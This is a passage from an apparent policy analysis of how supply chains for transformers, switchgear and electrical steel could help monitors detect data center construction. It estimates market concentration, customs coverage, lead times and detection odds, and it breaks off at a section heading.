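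If the five largest companies split 35%, the top of the range, equally, each has 7% and together they contribute 5 × 7², or 245. No other company can have more than 7%, so the remaining 65% could add at most nine companies at 7% and one at 2%, which brings the total to 690. Unequal shares among the five leaders would change this somewhat, but 690 is far below 1,800.

That estimate covers switchgear of every voltage. Global Market Insights' *Medium Voltage Switchgear Market Size & Share 2026-2035* (2026) covers only medium voltage and shows a more concentrated market, with 55% held by the top five: Schneider Electric (16%), Siemens (15%), ABB and Hitachi Energy (13% combined), Eaton (6%) and GE Vernova (5%). The squares of these shares add up to 711, and the other 45% of the market could add at most 225. The true figure should be a little lower, because ABB and Hitachi Energy are separate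 companies. The two estimates don't necessarily conflict, because medium-voltage switchgear was a $17.8 billion market in 2025, while MarketsandMarkets values all switchgear at $104 billion, much of it low-voltage equipment that more companies can make.

For power equipment sold to data centers, MarketsandMarkets' *Top Data Center Power Companies* gives Schneider Electric, ABB, Eaton, Vertiv and Delta Electronics a combined share of 41 to 43%. This category is looser, covering battery backup, generators and management software, and the list of 25 leading vendors includes Belden, which is best known for cable. The combined share is therefore a poor guide to the market for any one product. Donen and Pfeiffer, analysts at Morningstar, estimate in *Powering Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that three companies have roughly 70% of the market for uninterruptible power supplies. At 70%, those three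 would contribute at least 1,633 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, even if their shares were equal.

| Product and market | Leading companies | Their share | Minimum index | Source of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid-filled distribution transformers, US | 7 | over 80% | 914 | Federal Register |
| Medium-voltage dry-type transformers, US | 8 | over 80% | 800 | Federal Register |
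| Low-voltage dry-type transformers, US | 11 | over 80% | 582 | Federal Register |
| All switchgear, world | 5 | 20–35% | 80–245 | MarketsandMarkets |
| Medium-voltage switchgear, world | 5 | 55% | 711 | Global Market Insights |
| Data center power equipment, world | 5 | 41–43% | 336–370 | MarketsandMarkets |
| Uninterruptible power supplies, data centers | 3 | about 70% | 1,633 | Donen and Pfeiffer |

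The minimum in each row covers only the leading companies. It is calculated from their individual shares for medium-voltage switchgear and from equal shares for the other equipment. The true values are higher, perhaps much higher for liquid-filled transformers. If one manufacturer had about 40% of that market, or two had 30% each, the true value would exceed 1,800.

The commercial estimates deserve some suspicion. The upper end of MarketsandMarkets' range for switchgear is almost twice the lower end, and Global Market Insights attributes nearly 80% of its findings to interviews with people in the industry. Merger decisions would be a better test, because competition authorities can demand sales figures from the companies involved. Still, the errors would have to be very large to change the conclusion for medium-voltage switchgear. To reach 1,800 with the same relative sizes, the top five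 companies would need well over 80% of sales instead of 55%.

A bigger problem is that the index doesn't quite measure what a monitor needs to know. Antitrust agencies use it to help judge whether the leading companies can raise prices, but a monitor has to account for every company that could fill an order, however small. A market in which three companies have 25% each and another 25 companies have 1% each scores 1,900, which makes it highly concentrated, but a buyer who wants to avoid the three largest can turn to 25 others. A market of ten equal companies scores only 1,000, yet reports from those ten would cover all of it.

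Global Market Insights attributes the concentration in medium-voltage switchgear to product qualification, existing customer relationships, and the value utilities place on long-term support. These are good reasons for a utility to buy from Siemens, but they don't prevent other companies from building switchgear that works. Global Market Insights also reports that regional competitors remain relevant in standardized and price-sensitive applications. ASML's position in lithography is different in kind, because a buyer who rejects its most advanced machines cannot get even an inferior substitute from a local manufacturer.

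Large power transformers have fewer makers than distribution transformers, but the contrast is less sharp than the grid-connection view suggests. Behr (2022), in *How a transformer shortage threatens the grid*, counted only eight US-based manufacturers of high-voltage grid transformers. But the United States imports about 80% of its large power transformers, according to the Climate Leadership Council, so those eight companies' American plants supply only a minority. The law firm Foley & Lardner reports that Siemens Energy will open its first US factory for large power transformers in early 2027 and that Hitachi Energy is building one that should be the country's largest by 2028. The clearest difference from distribution transformers is the number of units. The Siemens Energy factory will make 57 a year at full capacity, so an inspector could follow each one from the test bay to its substation,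 which would be impossible with 1.5 million distribution transformers.

### How standards divide the market

World market shares can be a poor guide to what a buyer in one country can get. Switchgear and transformers in North America generally follow American standards, while most other countries use those of the International Electrotechnical Commission. The two systems differ in test procedures, construction and common voltages, so a manufacturer usually needs two product lines and two sets of tests to sell under both. Global Market Insights notes that North American buyers often insist on equipment that matches local standards and familiar designs.

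Eaton has 6% of the world market for medium-voltage switchgear, or about $1.07 billion in sales, and Global Market Insights ties its position closely to North American demand. The North American market was worth $3.92 billion in 2025. If Eaton made all of those sales there, it would have 27% of the region and would alone add about 740 points to a North American concentration index, more than the five leaders together contribute to the world index. The real figure must be lower, since Eaton also sells elsewhere, but North America is probably a good deal more concentrated than the world as a whole.

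Some of the barriers are physical. North American grids run at 60 hertz, while Chinese and European grids run at 50. The magnetic flux in a transformer core is proportional to the voltage divided by the frequency, so a 60-hertz transformer running at 50 hertz and the same voltage has to carry 20% more flux. Its core may saturate, which makes the current rise steeply and the unit overheat. A 50-hertz transformer will usually work on a 60-hertz supply if the voltages match, because its core is a little larger than it needs to be. Frequency is therefore a bigger barrier to using American transformers in China than to using Chinese transformers in America.

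Other barriers are legal. Since January 2026 the European Union has banned fluorinated gases in new switchgear of up to 24 kV. The ban mainly targets sulfur hexafluoride, an excellent insulator but a very strong greenhouse gas. Manufacturers without an alternative can no longer sell new gas-insulated switchgear in that voltage range in the EU. But gas-insulated designs bring in only about 30% of medium-voltage switchgear revenue worldwide, and most of the rest comes from air-insulated cabinets, which do not depend on the gas for insulation.

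Commercial developers are easier to monitor because they need an inspector's approval, an insurer and a utility willing to connect them, which leaves them with far fewer suppliers in any one country than exist worldwide. A government hiding a data center can exempt itself from its own electrical code, so it may not be limited to those suppliers.

### Chinese manufacturers

Asia accounts for about 45% of world sales of medium-voltage switchgear. China is the center of that market and has its own manufacturers at every step between the substation and the server hall. The Energy Department looked for manufacturers of dry-type transformers with cores of amorphous metal, an alternative to ordinary core steel, and found several Chinese companies advertising them. One of them, China Electric Equipment Group, had announced the successful start-up of 42 units at a data center. That is nearly as many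 as a 150 MW campus needs, although the units may have been smaller.

Estimates of how much of this equipment the United States gets from China vary. *America’s AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*, a report by Coalition for Prosperous America, which campaigns for tariffs, shows China's share of US transformer imports falling from 27% in 2020 to 10% in 2025, and its share of switchgear imports falling from 14% to 6%. But Yury Dvorkin of Johns Hopkins University puts China's share at close to 30% in some categories of both, according to 中财网's *美国万亿AI基建命门，被中国制造死死卡住* (2026), a Chinese account of a CNBC report. Both can be true, because the customs headings are broad. The transformer heading also includes phone chargers, power supplies and inductors, so China's share could be low for the whole heading but high for the equipment covered here.

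Demand from data centers is evidently drawing in Chinese equipment. Jinpan, a transformer maker based in Hainan, won more than four times as many new data center orders in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier, and its backlog of data center orders nearly tripled. China Money Network's *China's Role in the Trillion-Dollar Data Center Boom* (2026) connects this to AI projects, particularly in North America. American buyers have also turned to China for bigger units. The Coalition for a Prosperous America cites a count of more than 8,000 high-power transformers imported from China in the first ten months of 2025, compared with fewer than 1,500 in all of 2022. It gives no size threshold, and the total probably includes many units smaller than those in a data center's substation. However, a Wood Mackenzie analyst quoted by China Money Network says that data centers are turning to Chinese manufacturers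 for transformers above 100 MVA to get faster delivery, which is some evidence against the grid-connection view.

Some Chinese equipment may enter the United States recorded as another country's export. Between 2020 and 2025, China's transformer exports to Vietnam rose by $1.5 billion, and US transformer imports from Vietnam rose by almost the same amount. The Coalition for a Prosperous America sees this as a sign of possible rerouting to avoid tariffs. The evidence is weak because the customs heading for transformers also covers chargers and power supplies, which Vietnam's electronics factories handle in bulk. If rerouting is happening, a monitor using US customs records would find a trading company in Vietnam instead of the factory that made the equipment.

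The group makes a better case that switchgear imported from Mexico is made there. Mexico supplies 40% of US switchgear imports. Over the whole period, it shipped $41.5 billion of switchgear to the United States, about 90 times the $0.46 billion it bought from China. This rules out large-scale relabeling of finished cabinets, but the cabinets could still contain Chinese circuit breakers, which customs officials classify under other headings when they are sold separately.

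The US government is now trying to reduce these purchases. In August 2026, President Trump declared a national emergency over foreign-made equipment for the bulk-power system. Chi (2026) reports in *US grid equipment ban a 'political show,' contradicts real industrial needs* that the order does not name China. The order gives the Energy Department power to regulate certain transactions, according to China Money Network's *U.S. Data Center Vulnerabilities Exposed Amid Chinese Power Equipment Reliance* (2026). Kizhakedath (2026), in *US Ban on Chinese Power Equipment Threatens $22 Billion Import Market*, estimates that it could disrupt more than $22 billion of imports recorded since 2025. If the department requires buyers to document where their equipment comes from, they will produce some of the records that supplier-based monitoring would need. Those records may not cover medium-voltage equipment,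 because US law excludes local distribution from the bulk-power system, but much depends on how the department writes its rules.

A ban would leave fewer suppliers in the American market without making the Chinese manufacturers smaller. Leading Chinese manufacturers expect little harm because they earn only a small part of their revenue directly from the United States, according to China Daily's *Chinese firms unfazed by US grid equipment curbs* (2026). Companies tend to play down bad news to investors, but this claim is consistent with the size of the manufacturers' home market.

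Counting companies is of limited use when a state can buy all the equipment at home. If China wanted to build a secret data center, it could order everything from domestic suppliers, and the national authority that collects their records would also be Chinese. Schneider Electric makes equipment in France, the United States, China, India, Mexico and at least four other countries, and ABB has factories in more than 40 countries. Reporting by such multinationals would not solve the problem, because their Chinese factories would still be subject to Chinese law even if head office promised to report all sales.

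### Assemblers and the parts they buy

The counts so far treat the company named on the cabinet as the manufacturer, but that company may not have made all the parts. Any competent metalworking shop can handle the sheet steel, copper bar and wiring that make up much of a switchgear cabinet, and an assembler can buy the breakers and relays from ABB or Siemens. MarketsandMarkets mentions specialists in data center switchgear among the smaller suppliers, and the big companies sometimes buy these specialists. For example, Vertiv acquired the switchgear maker E&I Engineering in 2021 and is now among the largest suppliers of data center switchgear and distribution panels, according to Donen and Pfeiffer.

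Transformer companies also divide up the work. The Energy Department could not find any small manufacturer of liquid-filled transformers that makes its own cores. Only one of six small manufacturers of low-voltage dry-type units makes its own cores. Some small companies mainly design transformers and have other companies make parts of them.

A list of manufacturers would also miss refurbishers, which keep the old switchgear enclosure and copper bars and replace the breakers, relays or sensors. Global Market Insights attributes about 10% of medium-voltage switchgear revenue, or $1.78 billion in 2025, to refurbished equipment. Transformers are refurbished too. According to the Coalition for a Prosperous America, Crusoe, which is building OpenAI's 1.2 GW campus in Abilene, Texas, has refurbished transformers from closed power plants because new ones took too long to arrive. A violator could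 also refurbish old transformers, which might have been originally sold decades ago.

The vacuum interrupter is the obvious part for a monitor to track instead of the cabinets. When a medium-voltage breaker opens, an electric arc forms between its contacts. The interrupter encloses the contacts in a sealed ceramic bottle with almost no gas in it, so the arc goes out when the alternating current next passes through zero, within about a hundredth of a second. Making a bottle that holds its vacuum for decades takes special furnaces and very clean workshops, and an ordinary assembler would not attempt it.

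A breaker needs one interrupter for each of its three phases. If each of a campus's 60 transformers had its own breaker, the campus would need 180 interrupters, plus some for the incoming lines and feeders. But interrupters are small enough to stockpile, and the same models go into breakers for mines, railways and utilities. Eaton, Siemens and ABB make their own, while Chinese companies such as Shaanxi Baoguang sell them to other breaker makers. There seems to be no public estimate of market shares. A designer can also avoid using interrupters by protecting a transformer with a switch and fuses.

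Protective relays look even less promising for supplier-based monitoring. Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, ABB, Siemens and several Chinese companies make them, and the same relay can protect a data hall or a paper mill with different settings.

Many large transformers have an on-load tap changer, a mechanism that adjusts the ratio of turns between the coils while the transformer is running. The equipment maker Qualitrol describes the market for tap changers as highly concentrated, with Maschinenfabrik Reinhausen, Hitachi Energy and China's Huaming as the prominent suppliers. A monitor could use these suppliers' records to check what the makers of large power transformers report. But most distribution transformers have a much simpler device that an electrician sets once, with the power off, so a monitor would learn almost nothing about them from the same records.

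### Electrical steel

Nearly all transformer cores are made of grain-oriented electrical steel, a silicon steel whose crystals line up so that it magnetizes easily in one direction. Cleveland-Cliffs is the only company that produces it in the United States. The Japanese-owned Metglas is the only US producer of amorphous metal, the alternative core material. Core material supply appears to be the narrowest point in the supply chain, and Gordon (2026) calls it a monopoly in *A Transformer Shortage Threatens the Age of Electricity*.

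Cleveland-Cliffs' steel is in far fewer transformers than that suggests. According to the Congressional Research Service, 70 to 75% of the distribution transformers sold in the United States are finished there, but half to three-quarters of the cores in those transformers come from abroad. Cores made in the United States get 95% of their steel from one domestic supplier. Cleveland-Cliffs, the only American producer, therefore probably supplies the steel for between about 17% (0.70 × 0.25 × 0.95) and 36% (0.75 × 0.50 × 0.95) of the distribution transformers that Americans buy. If the Climate Leadership Council is right that imports make up half of the market, the range falls to between 12 and 24%. Some imported cores could contain American steel, but Cleveland-Cliffs complains that core makers in Canada and Mexico use steel from outside North America.

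A US tariff offers some evidence of how easily buyers can get around this point. In 2018 the United States put a 25% tariff on most imported steel, including electrical steel, but not on finished cores. Imports of cores rose from $29 million in 2016 to $205 million in 2019, and one industry analysis attributes the growth after 2018 to companies legally avoiding the duty on raw steel. The government did not extend the tariff, by then 50%, to cores and the steel sheets inside them until August 2025.

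The steelmaker also knows little about where its product ends up. It sells coils to companies that cut and stack them, and the steel goes into pole-mounted transformers, large power transformers and other grid equipment. A core for a 3 MVA transformer weighs roughly three tonnes, so a campus with 60 such transformers needs about 180 tonnes. For comparison, the transformer maker Howard told the Energy Department that meeting its proposed standards with amorphous cores would take another 600 million pounds (about 270,000 tonnes) of amorphous metal, more than a thousand times what the campus would use.

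The American monopoly is also unlikely to be permanent. Those responsible for keeping the power on have reason to see a single supplier as a weakness to fix. Producers in China, Russia, South Korea and the European Union already make grain-oriented steel, and Gordon wants the US government to support a second domestic supplier. U.S. Steel opened a new electrical steel line in Arkansas in 2023. The line is mostly for motor steel, but the company says it can also make steel suitable for transformers.

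Core makers might be more useful to a monitor than the steel mill. They cut each core for a particular size of transformer, so they know roughly what the transformer's rating will be, and they supply the small manufacturers that are hardest to monitor. Mexico and Canada accounted for about 95% of US core imports in 2019, so a scheme for the American market might need the cooperation of only three governments. The monitor would still have to work out which of the larger cores were going to data centers.

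## Whether an order for a data center can be recognized

Suppliers already sort some of their sales by type of customer. Penrod (2026), in *Data center purchases of electrical equipment up 80% since 2025*, reports that the American equipment maker Hubbell sold over 80% more to data centers in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Sales in the Hubbell segment that supplies data centers rose 22%, not counting acquisitions. To calculate the first figure, Hubbell must have labeled orders, or at least customers, as data center business. But to find a data center, a monitor has to connect an order to an address, which it can't do from a company-wide total. The company that signs the order is also often not the one that will run the site.

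### Who places the order

Large operators sometimes buy scarce equipment themselves and give it to a contractor to install. Even then, the name on the order may be unfamiliar. According to Oligarch Watch, CTC Property LLC, an xAI affiliate that manages the company's data center in Memphis, imported the Chinese transformers for the site.

On many other projects, an engineering, procurement and construction firm designs the site, buys the equipment and manages the building work, so the manufacturer's customer is that firm. POWER's *Transformers in 2026* reports that these firms now lock in equipment earlier than ever, because access to it increasingly determines which projects can go ahead. A firm with several clients can reserve factory capacity before assigning it to a project, so an order may not have a site yet.

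Most commercial and industrial buyers use distributors, which add another step. Wesco, a large distributor, operates in more than 50 countries. In the Department of Energy's *Distribution Transformer Webinar Text Alternative* (2026), the transcript of a March meeting, Wesco's Patrick Gorman describes the advantages of pooling demand from many utilities and sharing stock across a region. Shared stock would help after a storm, but a transformer built for stock has no final destination when it leaves the factory, and only the distributor learns later where it went.

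Brokers do something similar on a smaller scale. Patrick Tarver, who owns Bolt Electrical, told POWER that his firm acts as a middleman for transformer companies. He said it typically adds 12 to 15% to the factory's price and stays involved through the warranty. A broker with a few employees may therefore know more about the site than the factory does. Companies that build prefabricated power modules also buy transformers and switchgear, and the manufacturer ships those orders to another factory.

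These are all ordinary commercial arrangements. A monitor could follow a transformer through two or three sales if every seller, not just the manufacturer, reported the serial number on its nameplate.

### What the supplier knows about the site

It is hard for a manufacturer to sell medium-voltage switchgear without learning something about the site. The manufacturer needs to know the supply voltage, the current in each feeder and the largest fault current the local network can deliver, because the breakers have to interrupt it. It also needs to know the altitude, because thin air insulates and cools less well, and whether the site is in an earthquake zone, where cabinets need stronger frames and anchors.

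Engineers also have to calculate the relay settings so that the breaker closest to a fault opens first. They work from a single-line diagram, a drawing that shows how every power source, transformer, breaker and large load on the site connects. This is probably the most revealing document a supplier can hold, because a data center's diagram shows many identical power blocks, each with its own generator and battery backup, and few other buildings have a diagram like this. However, a supplier that provides only part of the equipment may see only that part of the drawing, and a distributor that orders for stock has no drawing to send.

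A data center is harder to recognize from an order for distribution transformers. The manufacturer needs to know the voltages, capacity, impedance and type of enclosure, but a 2.5 MVA unit that suits a data hall may suit a car factory equally well.

Before a transformer leaves the factory, technicians measure its turns ratio, winding resistance, impedance and losses, and test the insulation at well above the normal voltage. Buyers of large orders often send engineers to watch the tests. Technicians file the results by serial number. A monitor could use these records to confirm that the unit exists and check its rating, which would make it harder for a manufacturer to underreport its sales. But the records need not include the address where the transformer will be installed.

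Commissioning records show where equipment is installed, because the work happens at the site. Technicians check the equipment for damage from transport, inject current to see whether the relays trip at the right level, and test that the breakers operate in the right order. At a data center they then test the whole system together. They connect load banks, large electric heaters that stand in for the servers, and cut the utility supply to see whether the batteries and generators take over. Hospitals also test their generators, but not at tens of megawatts. Independent testing companies do much of this work, so a monitoring scheme limited to manufacturers would miss some of the best evidence of where equipment is.

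Service visits can also reveal sites that opened before an agreement began. Transformer oil absorbs gases when something inside the unit overheats or arcs, so owners of liquid-filled units usually have the oil sampled regularly. Breakers need periodic testing, and the batteries in a UPS wear out long before the transformers. A technician who downloads readings from the switchgear's meters can also see how the site uses power. Heavy use through the night would distinguish a large training run from an office, but not from a cold store. Many large operators also employ their own technicians, so the manufacturer may learn nothing more about a site once the warranty ends.

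### Size and repetition

According to a summary by the American Public Power Association, the research firm Wood Mackenzie forecast in April 2026 that hyperscale data centers in the United States (the very large sites of companies such as Microsoft and Meta) would need 9,395 pad-mounted transformers in 2030, up from 1,573 in 2025. It forecast that their need for medium-voltage switchgear would rise from 786 units to 4,698 over the same period.

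These figures seem to be yearly purchases. At 60 transformers for each 150 MW, 9,395 transformers would supply about 23 GW, and Wood Mackenzie expects US data center capacity to grow from 24 to 110 GW between 2026 and 2030, or about 21 GW a year. Wood Mackenzie probably calculated the figures by forecasting capacity and multiplying it by a standard list of equipment, because every product in the summary grows by the same factor of almost six, and both years have two transformers for each unit of switchgear. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how buyers group their orders.

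The 1,573 units for 2025 equal only about 0.1% of the distribution transformers that manufacturers shipped in the United States in 2021, but most of those were too small to be mistaken for data center equipment. A fair comparison would include only large three-phase transformers. There seems to be no public count of these, but their number can be estimated roughly.

Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) puts the 2025 shortage of three-phase pad-mounted transformers at 27,546 units, with demand 13% higher than supply. Supply was therefore about 212,000 units (27,546 / 0.13). According to the Federal Register, the manufacturer Howard told the Energy Department that 4.8% of its three-phase transformers deliver more than 2,000 amperes. The department expects most of these to be 2,000 or 2,500 kVA units with a 480-volt output. Howard also said that less than 1% of its three-phase pad-mounted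 transformers exceed 2,500 kVA and have an output of 600 volts or less. The last two rows of the table apply Howard's percentages to the whole supply.

| Comparison group | Units a year | 1,573 units (2025) as a share | 9,395 units (2030) as a share of the same total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All distribution transformers, 2021 | 1.5 million | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Three-phase pad-mounted, 2025 | about 212,000 | 0.7% | 4% |
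| Above 2,000 amperes | about 10,200 | 15% | 92% |
| Above 2,500 kVA, output up to 600 volts | under 2,120 | over 74% | over 440% |

Howard's percentages come from comments on a rule the department proposed in January 2023, and other manufacturers may sell a different mix, so the last two rows could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The bottom row also assumes that every hyperscale transformer is larger than 2,500 kVA, when many data centers use 2,500 kVA units. Even so, hyperscale data centers buy fewer than one in a hundred three-phase pad-mounted transformers, but they may buy around one in seven of the large ones, and perhaps most of those at 3 MVA. The forecast for 2030 nearly equals today's entire supply of large units. Another manufacturer, Prolec GE, told the department that industrial customers are the main buyers of units between 2,500 and 5,000 kVA. Either Prolec GE counted data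 centers as industrial customers or the market has changed since then.

Repetition is another clue. Utilities order an enormous variety of transformers because each one built its network separately, often with its own voltages. At the March meeting, Assistant Secretary Catherine Jereza put the number of configurations in the United States at almost 40,000. Brian Rowden of Oak Ridge National Laboratory said that ten basic attributes, such as voltage, capacity and mounting, allow 80,000 combinations, before accessories. (A separate page by the Department of Energy counts over 80,000 varieties nationwide, so the larger number may describe what is possible and not what utilities use.)

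Jake Westhoff of the manufacturer WEG said that a utility's contract covers between 10 and 150 designs for three-phase pad-mounted transformers alone. A data center designer wants to repeat the same design, because identical power blocks are quicker to install and can share spares. An order for sixty transformers of one design therefore looks unusual next to a utility's order for sixty of twenty designs.

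This clue may not work as well in other countries. National Grid started with about 700 transformer designs in its American territories and has cut 223 of them. In the United Kingdom it has 30 and expects to reduce that to 16. A British utility could easily order sixty identical transformers for ordinary streets, although most would presumably be smaller than a data center's.

Orders for solar farms are more likely to be mistaken for data center orders. Solar farms need rows of identical transformers to raise the output of their inverters to medium voltage, and manufacturers told the Energy Department that units above 2,500 kVA are typically used for this kind of work. The low-voltage side of these transformers is usually above 600 volts, so a monitor could distinguish them from data center units if the record gave voltage as well as capacity and quantity. Bitcoin mines are harder to distinguish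 because they use much the same transformers and voltages. However, they usually don't have generators or battery backup, so orders for that equipment would help a monitor tell the two apart.

In 2013 the Energy Department considered a separate efficiency class for data center transformers and tried to write a legal definition of them. To qualify, a transformer would have needed a nameplate marking it for data center use only and a limit on the surge of current when switched on. It would also have needed at least two features from a list that included copper windings, an electrostatic shield and a rating for harmonic currents. The department dropped the idea, partly because several of the criteria had nothing to do with efficiency and partly because manufacturers might use the class to get around the standards.

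That definition covered only low-voltage dry-type units, not the transformers that step down medium voltage. But it suggests that data center transformers may be hard to recognize by their design. Only the required nameplate wording referred directly to data centers, and other customers can have good reasons to order the remaining features.

For a small site, the size of an order and the repetition of identical units provide almost no information about whether the buyer is building a data center. Three identical 2.5 MVA transformers could power 5,000 H100s, a medium-sized factory or a depot for electric trucks. A monitor would have to look at what else the buyer ordered. Matching generators, a large UPS and enough cooling to remove nearly all the heat from 6 MW would suggest a data center. But four different companies might sell the transformers, generators, UPS and cooling, and each would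 see only its own order.

### Lead time as warning time

The time between an order and its delivery gives a monitor a chance to investigate before a site can operate. In mid-2025 the average wait in the United States was 128 weeks for a power transformer and 44 weeks for switchgear, according to Wood Mackenzie. For three-phase pad-mounted transformers, the wait had risen from 30 weeks to 46 in one quarter.

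A data center building takes about two years to construct, according to *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). If the owner wants everything ready at the same time, a power transformer with a 128-week wait has to be ordered about six months before construction starts. Switchgear with a 44-week wait can be ordered more than a year after the start. Allowing time for installation and testing moves both orders some months earlier. On those figures, only the power transformer order gives a warning before satellites could photograph the building work. The construction site is already visible when switchgear and distribution transformers are ordered, although those orders might help an analyst decide whether it is a data center or a warehouse.

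The figures for 2026 are less consistent. For power transformers, Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives lead times of more than 12 months for most units and more than 24 months for the largest. Jereza put the wait for large substation and generator transformers at three to four years, and Dunlop (2026), in *Transformer shortages are straining America's power grid*, cites analysts at the consulting firm PwC for waits of up to four years. Tarver says 12 to 14 months is possible for any voltage class, counting from approval of the engineering drawings. As a broker, Tarver has an obvious interest in quoting short waits, but part of the disagreement comes from definitions. A "power transformer" can be a 20 MVA unit or a 1,000 MVA one, and the wait is shorter when counted from the approved drawings instead of the order. For the 50 to 100 MVA units in a data center's substation,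 the wait is probably between 1 and 2.5 years.

There is no equally specific update for switchgear. Wood Mackenzie's April 2026 report gives lead times of 18 to 36 months for critical data center components. If that range applies to medium-voltage switchgear, the wait is at least 75% longer than in mid-2025, and some orders now come before construction starts. Lead times for distribution transformers may have shortened. Carlos Gaytan of Prolec GE told the March meeting that they had returned to normal over the previous several months, apart from delays with some special components.

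Long waits also make orders less informative. Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* describes buyers reserving production slots further ahead, and Global Data Center Hub reports that developers now order power equipment years before a project has a customer or final approval. Its example is seven gas turbines that the oil company Chevron ordered roughly two years before it signed an agreement to sell their power to Microsoft. At the time, a monitor would have learned from the order only that an oil company wanted turbines. The earlier the order, the less anyone, including the buyer, knows about where the equipment will end up. A monitor would therefore need to see changes to orders as well as the original paperwork.

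Suppliers stay in touch with customers who are waiting for delivery. Ben Boucher of Wood Mackenzie says manufacturers have gone back to buyers with year-old purchase orders and demanded 20% more to keep the delivery date. He says hyperscale operators pay because opening late would cost them more. A manufacturer that bargains like this has a strong commercial reason to find out which customers are building data centers.

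A monitor should not count on the warning time lasting. Gordon expects the American shortage to continue through 2030, but new factories are opening. If waits for distribution transformers return to their 2019 length of three to six months, an order will give only that much warning before delivery.

### Customs records and the xAI shipments

Customs records don't depend on suppliers agreeing to report, and they cover most of the power transformers and perhaps half of the distribution transformers that Americans buy.

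International customs codes classify transformers by type of insulation and power capacity. Liquid-filled units fall into three bands: up to 650 kVA, from 650 to 10,000 kVA, and above 10,000 kVA. These bands separate data hall transformers from the smaller ones that serve a row of houses and the larger ones in substations, but a 3 MVA data center unit is in the same band as a 750 kVA unit for a supermarket and a 5 MVA unit for a solar farm. The codes distinguish switchgear even less, because assembled panels for anything above 1,000 volts share one heading, whether they are for a server hall, a mine or a railway.

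The codes also leave out the output voltage, which would be the most useful clue. During the Energy Department's rulemaking on efficiency standards, the National Association of Home Builders submitted data showing that imports of liquid-filled transformers above 2,500 kVA had grown sharply, and worried that stricter standards would hurt that trade. The department replied that most such units would be substation or large power transformers, which have outputs far above 600 volts and were not covered by its standards. Because the data gave no output voltages, neither side could use them to count the transformers in question, and a monitor would have the same problem.

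Individual shipping documents contain more detail. A bill of lading, which a carrier issues for a cargo, lists the sender and receiver and briefly describes the goods. Oligarch Watch used bills of lading compiled by Datamyne, a commercial service, and found at least eight shipments of transformers from China to CTC Property LLC since October 2024. The descriptions specified three-phase transformers filled with mineral oil and gave the customs capacity bands.

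The journalists' documents didn't include the number of transformers or the site's capacity. The packages averaged about two tons each, while a complete 3 MVA transformer weighs perhaps seven or eight tons and a substation transformer far more, so many of the packages were presumably radiators, bushings and other parts that the manufacturer shipped separately. Nobody could estimate the site's capacity from the total weight without knowing how that weight was divided between the two sizes of transformer.

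Colossus was already famous, and a reporter who knows which affiliate manages a data center can look up that affiliate's imports. A monitor searching for an undeclared site would have to sort through thousands of transformer shipments, pick out one unfamiliar company, and then find out what it does. Searching import records is much better suited to checking a declared site, where the monitor already knows the owner's name.

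A government could do more with this material than journalists can. It could require importers to state the equipment's output voltage and installation address, and it could compare import records with tax and planning files that are not public. Buyers might not object much to the added disclosure, but each country would have to enforce it, and it wouldn't help when the importer is a distributor buying for stock.

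### How much partial reporting would catch

Suppose that only some suppliers report their sales, and that together they make a share c of all sales. If a site buys from one supplier chosen at random in proportion to sales, the chance that its order gets reported is c. If it buys from k suppliers, each chosen independently, the chance that none of them reports is (1 − c) multiplied by itself k times. The chance that at least one reports is therefore

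1 − (1 − c)^k

The five largest switchgear companies have at most 35% of world sales, according to MarketsandMarkets. If only those five reported, and each of a site's suppliers independently had a 35% chance of being one of them, a site with one supplier would have a 35% chance of appearing in the records, and a site with four would have an 82% chance (1 − 0.65⁴).

| Share of sales reported (c) | One supplier | Two suppliers | Four suppliers |
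|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 36% | 59% |
| 35% | 35% | 58% | 82% |
| 55% | 55% | 80% | 96% |
| 80% | 80% | 96% | 99.8% |

The same method works when coverage differs by product. If coverage is 55% for medium-voltage switchgear and 80% for liquid-filled transformers, the monitor would miss both purchases 9% of the time (0.45 × 0.20) and see at least one of them 91% of the time. The best argument for collecting records from a fragmented industry is that a data center has to buy several kinds of equipment, and the monitor needs only one of the sellers to report.

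The table makes monitoring look easier than it would be. Many owners buy switchgear, transformers and battery backup from the same company, which makes k smaller than the number of products. If one company supplies everything, the chance of detection drops to c. A report is also useful only if the monitor recognizes that the order is for a data center. If the monitor recognizes half of the reported orders, each supplier contributes c/2 instead of c, and the 82% in the example falls to 54%.

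The most serious problem is that the formula assumes buyers ignore which suppliers report. A government hiding a site could buy only from suppliers outside the scheme, and the chance of a report would then be zero, whatever the value of k. The formula describes how completely a monitor would see honest buyers, so a high figure in the table is not evidence that the monitor would detect buyers who are hiding a site.

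A secretive buyer may not have perfect control over a project. A contractor might substitute another brand, or an assembler might use a reporting company's breakers. If each of four purchases had a 10% chance of reaching a reporting company this way, the chance of at least one report would be 34%. The 10% is only an illustration, and nobody seems to have the data to estimate the real figure.

Checking transformer orders would also produce many false alarms. By the estimate above, manufacturers supply about 10,200 large three-phase transformers a year in the United States, and around 8,600 of them go to buyers other than hyperscale data centers. If those buyers order three at a time, they place nearly 2,900 orders a year that look about the same as an order for a site with 5,000 H100s. Inspectors could not visit all of these buyers, most of which would be factories, hospitals and smaller data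 centers with nothing to hide.

Large orders are easier to recognize because they are rare. Even if all 8,600 of those transformers were sold in lots of sixty, there would be only about 143 such orders a year. The real number must be much lower, because few customers other than data centers need sixty large transformers at once. A national authority could check every order by telephone and visit the sites of the few it could not explain. It would have to add up deliveries by address, because owners build large campuses in phases and order the equipment in batches. If sellers reported their deliveries, the authority could probably identify an ordinary 150 MW campus from its distribution transformers alone.

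Most of the data centers found this way would be legal and declared, and the monitor would have to match each order to a site on the list. Unbuilt projects would complicate this. Wood Mackenzie counts about 600 GW of planned US data centers that are still looking for power, compared with 183 GW that have signed construction or supply agreements with utilities. Wood Mackenzie's *The US data centre electrical equipment market* warns that plans change quickly and that some projects will never reach construction. Developers who order early will sometimes abandon a site while its transformers are still on order. An inspector who visits the delivery address may find that nothing has been built there, and the transformer may go to another project under a different name.

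## What the grid connection shows and which sites it misses

A grid connection stays with its site, unlike a transformer on order, which can go to another project. A developer who wants power from the transmission network has to tell a utility where the site is, how much power it needs and when. The utility then works out what it would have to build. The grid connection is attractive to a monitor because it involves this application, a few custom-made transformers and a substation that satellites can photograph.

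### What a monitor learns there

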